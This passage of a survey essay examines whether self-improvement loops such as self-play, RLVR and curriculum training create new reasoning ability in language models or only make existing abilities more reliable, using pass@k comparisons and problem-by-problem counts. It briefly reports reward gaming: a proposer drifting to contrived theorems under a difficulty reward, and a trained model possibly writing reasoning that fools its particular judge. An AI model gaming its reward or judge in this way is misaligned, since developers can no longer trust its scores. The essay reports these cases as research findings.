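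AlphaZero began with random weights, so nearly all of its skill must have come from the loop. When a pretrained model improves at mathematics after practising on code, the loop may have improved its reasoning in general, or may only have made it use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining. AlphaZero shows that self-play can create competence, but to show that it did so in a particular language model, researchers would still have to test what that model could do beforehand.

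### When self-play stops helping

So far, the gains from self-play on language models tend to fade. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. In R-Zero, the model writes its own questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct. Accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing abilities and not just becoming less consistent.

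Wang and colleagues found that performance rose, plateaued and then fell in all six loops they tested, including R-Zero, STaR and Absolute Zero. To see why, they trained a small model on the text from each round and measured how much worse it predicted the text from the next. By round 3 of the R-Zero run the difference was about zero, which means the loop had stopped producing anything new. In a version of the loop that they stopped before the decline, adding outside problems raised the average mathematics score by another 2.1 points.

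Most of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may keep improving for longer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on tasks similar to its training puzzles levelled off after about 200 training steps, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters continued to improve.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, attribute the plateaus to the proposer, the copy of a model that writes practice theorems in Lean for another copy to try to prove. When the reward depended only on difficulty for the prover, the proposer drifted towards long, contrived statements. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the theorems the researchers wanted to prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*,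 address the same drift mathematically, with a measure of diversity that a proposer could try to maximise.

To address this, Bailey and colleagues showed the proposer the theorems that the prover hadn't yet proved, and had a third copy of the model, the Guide, score how relevant and clearly stated each practice theorem was. After 200 rounds, their seven-billion-weight model had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-weight model did in four attempts each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target during those rounds, and had trained on them too. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Self-play's projected long-run solve rate was 7% higher.

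That success depended on several inputs from outside the model. People supplied the target theorems, and Lean checked the proofs. One OpenAI model removed theorems that translation errors had made impossible to prove, and another wrote 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its output format. The researchers also read generated theorems during a long trial run and adjusted the Guide's instructions whenever they saw a flaw. Without the Guide and the list of unproved targets, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

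Other loops have similar hidden inputs. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes a "zero-data" method for teaching models to use software tools, but a user specifies the mix of subject areas and how many tools each task should involve. According to the paper, this is because a model with only generic instructions keeps writing the same few kinds of task. In *Absolute Zero*, the interpreter rejects invalid puzzles before training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that when nothing controlled which tasks entered training in a loop of this type, performance collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tried.

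### Whether the verifier sets the ceiling

Two surveys from 2026 treat the verifier as central to self-improvement. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that higher-ranked verifiers go with stronger improvement. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues counted 55 working loops across 22 fields. For 53 of them, the usual way to check work in the field was to run a test or simulation, or to reproduce a known result. The ease of checking work in a field predicted the number of loops there better than models' existing capability in that field did.

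Tan and colleagues' count shows where people have built loops, and people naturally build them where checking is easy. It doesn't show how good any of the loops got, so it doesn't establish that a loop can get only as good as its verifier.

The self-play experiments suggest that a loop can also stall well below what its verifier would allow. Bailey and colleagues used the same proof checker throughout, but their results still depended on which practice theorems the model saw. Absolute Zero's interpreter is almost never wrong about what a program prints, but Absolute Zero still declined with the rest in Wang and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate bottleneck, which their ranking of verifiers doesn't cover.

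The verifier limits what a loop can reward. If it scores a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one, training will favour both equally. In sharpening, the verifier is the model's own probabilities, so the loop can at best produce the answer that was already most probable under the base model. A better verifier raises this limit, but the loop also needs problems that the model can learn from.

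### A checklist for auditing a loop

- Starting model: What had the checkpoint already learned from, and had anyone tuned it to follow instructions?
- Problems: Who wrote them or designed their format, and how closely do they resemble the test?
- Answers and hints: Did the model ever see a correct answer, or train on text written with one in view?
- Verifier: What does it know that the model doesn't, how many verdicts did it give, and which wrong answers would it accept?
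- Tools and search: Did a program do part of the work during training, and is it still available in the test?
- Other models: Did a stronger model write examples, filter data or score answers?
- Human choices: Who picked the prompts, the settings, the stopping point and the checkpoint, and had they seen test scores when they did?
- Removal tests: How much of the gain remains when researchers take each of these inputs away?

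## Giving the base model many attempts

If a loop has only made existing abilities more reliable, the base model should catch up with the trained model as both get more attempts. Researchers test this by giving both models the same large number of attempts at each problem and counting the problems each solves at least once.

### Running the comparison

1. Choose problems the loop did not train on, and give both models the same prompts, length limit and verifier.
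2. Draw n attempts at each problem from each model and count the correct ones.
3. From those counts, estimate pass@k for every k up to n, and plot one curve per model.
4. Find the number of attempts at which the base model's curve overtakes the trained model's, if it ever does.
5. Find the smallest k at which the base model's pass@k matches the trained model's pass@1.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives five points on each curve for Qwen2.5-7B and the olympiad-style problems from the earlier example:

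| Attempts (k) | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The curves cross somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. The base model needs only five or six attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. (I would use this table only as an illustration. Zhou describes the figures as direct measurements, but at 1 and 256 attempts, those for the base model and the first training run equal Yue and colleagues' to the decimal on two test sets, although Zhou trained for much longer.)

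The number of attempts is a rough measure of compute. If the trained model writes answers three times as long, a comparison at equal compute should give the base model three times as many attempts.

A crossing shows that training lowered the success rate on some problems, unless it is due to sampling noise. If every problem's success rate had risen or stayed the same, the trained model's curve could not fall below the base model's at any k. But a crossing doesn't show that all the gains were elicitation, since the model can learn to solve a few new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

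If the curves don't cross, that doesn't show that training created new competence either. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.3% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 54% to 92%, even though the base model could already solve it. The curves compare totals, so judging a particular gain also requires checking which problems each model solved.

### The evidence across models and subjects

The Qwen run was one part of a much larger study. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in three areas:

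| Area | Base models | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

For the mathematics tests, the researchers drew between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples. Other groups had trained most of the models, so the results don't depend on one team's methods.

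The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, even a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points at the first attempt eventually disappeared with more attempts.

Training makes a model's output less varied, which could explain the loss if later attempts mostly repeat earlier ones. To check, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better. Less varied output therefore explains only part of the loss.

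The decline was not universal. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six finished slightly ahead of the base model on the 821 held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500. GRPO's deficit of about seven problems could easily be due to chance. If two equally good models disagreed on 60 problems, a net difference of seven or eight would be unremarkable.

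Longer training reduced coverage. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while pass@1 rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the same period, so most of the later improvement didn't carry over to new problems.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. On these problems, the base model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

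### Whether the base model would have written the same solutions

Solving the same problem doesn't require solving it the same way. To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable it was to the base model. For an answer of T tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

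Yue and colleagues had the base model and the trained model each write 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. They then measured the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model's distribution.

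Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can hide a crucial step that the base model would almost never take, because it averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, the answer's perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if that token were certain. The lists of solved problems are better evidence because they record what the base model produced.

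### Learning from a stronger teacher

Pass@k curves would be of little use for judging RLVR if they never showed an expansion, so Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled model stayed well above the base model along the whole curve, whereas the version trained with RLVR did not.

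So the test can detect a large expansion when one happens. But distillation isn't evidence that a self-improvement loop can produce one, because the stronger teacher is an outside input.

RLVR also left much of the base model's potential unused. On the held-out olympiad-style problems, pass@1 after training with any of the six algorithms was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if RLVR can only elicit existing knowledge, it could in principle still raise pass@1 substantially.

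Yue and colleagues later softened their conclusion. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that current RLVR "does not" elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and in the fifth they changed this to "rarely". In their 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they said that gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary". They reported that the pattern still held in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RLVR. The weaker wording fits their data better, since their programming results include a newly solved problem. In an FAQ, they also say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome.

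### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model that gets hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Programs are much harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, mainly for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning. Of the hard problems left, the base model had a sound solution to five of six, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of these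 successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

Even when a person checks a solution by hand, it isn't always obvious whether the reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print as correct a base model's solution to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses a valid formula but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one total and 805 instead of 905 for another. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A strict marker would reject this solution, but it would be wrong to call it a guess.

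In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

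The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in the training set.

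So part of the AIME gain counts as creation if the verifier requires sound reasoning and the budget is 1,024 attempts. The strength of this conclusion depends on how reliable the judge is. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge, ran it several times on each solution, and tried three ways of combining its verdicts. They also inspected some of its rejections by hand and agreed with them. But they acknowledge that training may instead have taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

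They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let c be the probability that the model's reasoning is sound, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is

m = cα + (1 − c)β

If s is the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

- sound reasoning: (α − m)/s = (1 − c)(α − β)/s
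- faulty reasoning: (β − m)/s = −c(α − β)/s

As long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning (α > β), its average advantage is positive and that of faulty reasoning is negative. For example, suppose 10% of the reasoning is sound, and sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 5%. One in three right answers then comes from faulty reasoning, but the average advantage is still about +2.24 for sound reasoning and −0.25 for faulty reasoning.

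This explains how reasoning can improve without the model gaining new competence, because an update can reinforce sound reasoning only if the model already produces it some of the time. Even after 400 training steps, some of the reasoning was still flawed. The model by then answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question in this group, the judge found sound reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers.

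Programming solutions can be tested without a judge of reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the model it was before RLVR training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The trained model had a clearly higher pass@k on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, including at large k. Skywork-OR1, another model trained with RLVR, also stayed ahead of the same distilled model on the newest version, and at large k its lead came only from medium and hard problems.

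These results are hard to attribute to lucky guesses, and they conflict with the pattern Yue and colleagues saw in programming. The two groups tested different models with different training, so both could be right. A crossing is common after RLVR but not universal.

### A small loop with an exact verifier

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran the comparison on a loop that fit on one graphics card. The loop used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and no larger model.

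In each task, the model gets two examples of a text transformation on inputs such as names, dates or email addresses, and must write a short program that performs it. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model hasn't seen. The program counts as correct only if every output matches exactly, which makes it hard to succeed by luck.

Strozzi generated the tasks by writing random programs and running them, which is much easier than working out a program from its outputs. The loop resembled STaR without the hints, and Strozzi never trained the model on the hidden program behind a task. The base model for this comparison was a version of Qwen3 that had already been fine-tuned on tasks with up to three building blocks.

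There were 200 easy test tasks, with up to three building blocks, and 200 hard ones, with up to four. After two rounds the results were:

| Attempts | Easy, base | Easy, trained | Hard, base | Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

(For the single attempt, the model always chose the most probable next token.)

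The trained model was ahead of the base model at eight attempts but behind at 64. On easy tasks, going from eight attempts to 64 added 22 points for the base model but only 8.5 for the trained one. The base model with eight attempts also beat the trained model with one attempt on both sets. Strozzi repeated the training to get four independent runs. In every run, the base model was ahead at 64 attempts on both easy and hard tasks, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200.

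This is good evidence that the loop mostly made existing solutions more common, at least for this kind of task. The gain at eight attempts is well within what the base model reached with 64 attempts. The totals alone don't rule out a few new solutions.

The gains also shrank from the first round to the second in all four runs. On easy tasks, the pass@8 score rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. Strozzi had looked for accelerating gains as a sign that the loop was building on its own results. Their absence is weaker evidence than the crossing, because a loop that created new competence could also have diminishing returns, and two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

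Strozzi notes that the verifier could reward only correct programs that the model had already written, and nothing in the loop encouraged the model to explore. A longer loop, or one with a different source of training signal, might behave differently.

### Making repeated attempts useful

In a separate experiment, Strozzi trained another copy of the model as a critic to choose among several attempts. The critic judged whether a program was likely to work on unseen examples.

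The generator wrote eight programs for each easy task, and the interpreter discarded any that failed on the two visible examples. The critic then chose among the rest. Across six ways of dividing the examples into visible and hidden ones, the critic's choices solved 9.1 percentage points more tasks than a simple choice among the surviving programs. In one of those divisions, the critic raised the score from 33.5% to 42.5%, and a perfect choice would have reached 44.0%.

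Strozzi checked two of the six divisions task by task. In both, the whole gain came from tasks where the surviving programs gave different outputs for the hidden examples. This is expected, because choosing between programs that behave identically can't change the result. Across all six divisions, the critic chose correctly on about 92.5% of the tasks where the outputs differed, compared with 53.3% for the simple choice.

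The critic raised the final score by selecting from programs the generator had already written, without making the generator any better at writing them. This gain is elicitation for the system as a whole, although the critic had to learn to judge programs. High coverage can therefore have practical value when a good selector is available.

### How training can lose rare solutions

By the reweighting formula, training should make every correct answer more common, so the curves should never cross. They do cross, which Zhou attributes to real training using only a small sample of answers.

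Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and GRPO draws eight answers at a time. All eight will be wrong about 92.3% of the time (0.99⁸), and when that happens, the group gives no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared weights and may make the rare solution even less likely before the loop has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

Zhou predicted that the losses would mainly be boundary problems, his term for problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of its attempts. To test this, he changed GRPO so that, on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts, training ignored the reward and only discouraged the model from moving away from the base model's predictions. In a study of 3,000 problems, the base model solved an average of 654 boundary problems that the model trained with ordinary GRPO did not. With the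 altered GRPO, the average was 91.

The arithmetic behind the explanation is sound, but those counts need checking because an appendix table in the same paper lists about 201 losses across all problems with ordinary GRPO, fewer than the 654 reported for boundary problems alone. The experiment supports the idea that training can lose rare solutions, but it doesn't reliably measure how many.

On the olympiad-style test set, the protected model scored 29.0% with one attempt and 73.0% with 256, both higher than the base model's scores. Zhou does not interpret this as the discovery of new kinds of solution. Making a rare solution somewhat more common will also raise the score at 256 attempts, so the improvement is compatible with elicitation.

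### When more attempts change the verdict

AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its base model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues gave the base model more attempts at the same problems, it solved three within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

A correct answer alone would mean little, since 5,120 random guesses would almost certainly include it. Yue and colleagues therefore published an example of correct reasoning for each problem. All four gains looked like new competence when the base model had 64 attempts, and like elicitation when it had 5,120.

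## Checking tasks the base model never solves

If a base model never solves a problem and the trained model solves it reliably, training may well have created the ability. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the base model got, as the AceReason-Nemotron problems showed.

### What a zero rules out

When K attempts at a problem all fail, setting (1 − p)^K to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

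p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For 30 or more attempts, this is close to 3/K.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

Even the last of these bounds does not rule out elicitation. At a success rate of 0.29%, about one in 22 GRPO groups of 16 answers would contain a correct answer, so a loop that kept returning to the problem would sometimes have a correct answer to reinforce.

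When a base model fails every sampled attempt at many problems, a trained model may solve some of them by chance. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 0.3% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each, it will miss about 46 of them. Another 256 attempts by the same model would solve about 25 of those 46. If the second batch came from a trained model instead, an evaluator could mistake those 25 solutions for new abilities. The simplest safeguard is to draw a second batch from the base model too.

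A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the base model can't solve a task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 sampled attempts, the base model solved all 29.

### New successes behind a falling total

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for new successes in a training run whose coverage was falling (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass.

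They argue that most of this training couldn't have raised pass@256. Suppose one of the eight attempts at a problem is right and the model's true success rate is about 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15. More training on this problem can make the model more reliable, but it can barely raise pass@256, which is already almost 1. The updates can still make rare solutions to other problems less likely, as Zhou also argues.

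A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a true success rate well below 1/8. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 4% of the time, and pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this in a second calculation, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. By that estimate, a small increase in success rate still raises pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes in eight attempts as on a problem with one.

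The scores fit this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems. Of 976 problems kept out of training, the base model solved 711 within 256 attempts and failed the other 265. After 20 passes, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711. A pass@k curve would show only the net loss of 114 problems.

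These 38 gains may be due to chance. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and it has one success across two equal batches, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the second batch is about 3%, and with ten it is below 0.1%. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 21 were answered correctly only once. Three were answered correctly five or more times, and one of those at least ten times. After only two passes, the trained model had solved 70 of the 265 problems, but again only three of them five or more times.

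With 976 problems in the comparison, a few could show five successes for the trained model and none for the base model by luck alone. The data therefore firmly support very few new abilities. The losses are better supported, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

Some of the zeros may also come from how responses were scored. In the problem-by-problem count, the base model leaves 193 problems in the OlympiadBench test set unsolved. The paper's main results imply only about 145, but they are based on a looser rule under which a response is correct if any of its boxed answers is right. If the stricter count rejected correct answers because of their placement, training could have "solved" some of those problems by teaching the model where to put the answer.

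In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these attempts, but here every wrong answer received a reward of −1. Each update made the sampled wrong answers less probable, which left more probability for everything else, including any correct answer. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both difficult test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

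This is good evidence about what causes the decline, but weaker evidence that training creates new competence. If the base model has a 99% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, it will still fail eight times in a row about 87% of the time. The restricted run must have included many problems like this, which the base model could already solve with enough attempts.

### Getting past problems that give no reward

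A loop that learns only from its successes needs some other way to start learning problems it never solves. One option is to train longer on other problems, since practice on short sums helped GPT-J with longer ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite *ProRL* (2025) for the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model never solved, even with extensive sampling.

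Longer training can raise scores after they seem to have levelled off. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But accuracy doesn't measure how many problems the model has become able to solve, and in Chen and colleagues' run, more training reduced coverage. So long runs need the same problem-by-problem check as short ones.

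The other option is to bring in help for the problems that give no reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Give the current model 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Pick 20 to 43 problems, some that the model solves only after many attempts and some that it never solves.
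3. Have a teacher model write a worked solution to each, and fine-tune on those solutions.
4. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some successes.

They applied this to five models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 and lost 38 that the base models had solved, whereas in Chen and colleagues' run, losses outnumbered gains by four to one.

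The counts are inexact. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

Some of the base models also scored suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.0%. A limit on answer length or a problem with the prompt could cause this, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to work within the test's conditions. Ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

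The larger question is how much of the gain came from the teacher. Even a few dozen worked solutions can teach a model a new method. Cai and colleagues compare their models with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with models that received only the teacher's solutions. Their results support the claim that a loop with a little outside help can extend the range of tasks a model can solve, but they don't show that the loop could have done so alone.

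### Training on slightly harder problems

It is hard to judge whether self-improvement has created new competence in a pretrained model, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data the model was trained on. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter network from random weights.

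The model first trained on two million addition problems with correct answers, using numbers of up to 16 digits. The numbers were written backwards, units first, which makes carrying easier. The model then answered 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and trained on its own unchecked answers. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. Eventually the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had never been given a correct answer for numbers longer than 16 digits.

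| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Model reached | Filter on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, written backwards | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Voting |

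The harder tasks needed filters because mistakes build up. If some of the 11-digit answers are wrong, the model trains on them and does worse at 12 digits, which makes the next set of training answers worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds.

Wrong answers to longer problems are often too short because the model leaves out digits or steps, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. For voting on multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five copies of the model from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed, since wrong answers tend to differ between copies. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, single copies were right 31% of the time on average, and the answers kept by the vote were right 93.3% of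 the time.

Neither filter uses the correct answer, but people still supplied the first set of answers, the order of difficulty, and the knowledge that harder problems have longer answers. A faster schedule reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. For this kind of schedule, the researchers used accuracy on test problems to decide how far to go in each round, which requires an answer key.

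Lee and colleagues tested only one answer per problem, rather than thousands, so they did not measure the starting model's coverage. More attempts would probably not have helped much. Even a model that got each digit right 80% of the time, independently, would write 100 correct digits only about twice in ten billion attempts. For any realistic number of attempts, the improvement counts as new competence, and the loop achieved it without a verifier with access to the answers.

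The self-improvement loop also depended on a series of problems, each only slightly harder than the last. Lee and colleagues point out that mathematics and ordinary language have no agreed measure of difficulty for ordering problems this way. The loop failed on multiplication without written intermediate steps, because the model couldn't solve problems even slightly longer than those it had trained on.

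### Combining functions the model already knows

A model adds longer numbers by repeating the same procedure more times. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine different procedures.

One experiment used 25 functions that transform a string, for example by sorting its characters or removing adjacent repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Nobody had used those names for those functions before, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not have learned in pretraining which function each name referred to.

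In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues showed the model each function's code, had it work out the output for various strings, and kept the correct attempts. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they used RLVR to train the model to predict the output of two functions applied in sequence, given only the functions' names. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

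They also tried two alternatives, reinforcement learning on single functions and rejection fine-tuning on pairs. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on its own correct answers, like STaR without the hints.

| Second stage | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
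| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

With four functions in sequence, accuracy rose from about 1% to 15%, even though the model had never trained on more than two.

Given more attempts, the model from the first stage began to catch up on problems with one or two functions, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But on harder problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little new ability because they trained and tested models on problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so there was little to gain from learning a new skill.

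The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions and pairs of them raised this to 35%, without any Countdown puzzles. Training on single functions alone raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

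One good objection to calling this creation is that reinforcement learning may have restored a habit that the first stage had suppressed. Llama's pretraining data probably contained many nested functions. The first stage then trained the model on single functions only, after which it ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of its responses to three-function problems. Telling the first-stage model to work from the innermost function outwards would help to test this. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs failed, which counts somewhat against the objection, since a suppressed habit ought to be easy to restore.

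### When composition fails to appear

Other experiments also show that practising skills separately isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts was effective if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

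The two studies may have reached different results because they began with problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for two-function problems, which it could already sometimes solve. In *Select and Improve*, the shortest chain used for reinforcement learning had three parts, and a model that had never seen a chain may have had no successes to learn from. If so, both results describe the same process, but only Yuan and colleagues included problems easy enough for the model to start learning from.

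Some later experiments with string functions can show that training extends a model's ability to compose functions, but not that training creates this ability, because the starting models had already seen compositions. The starting model in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had trained on all 441 ordered pairs of its 21 functions, and the one in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) had seen worked examples of combinations.

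The extension seems to carry over to more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first is needed for the second. A model with four billion parameters trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. But Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new shapes of expression but remained weak on expressions nested entirely on the right-hand side.

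### A model whose whole history is known

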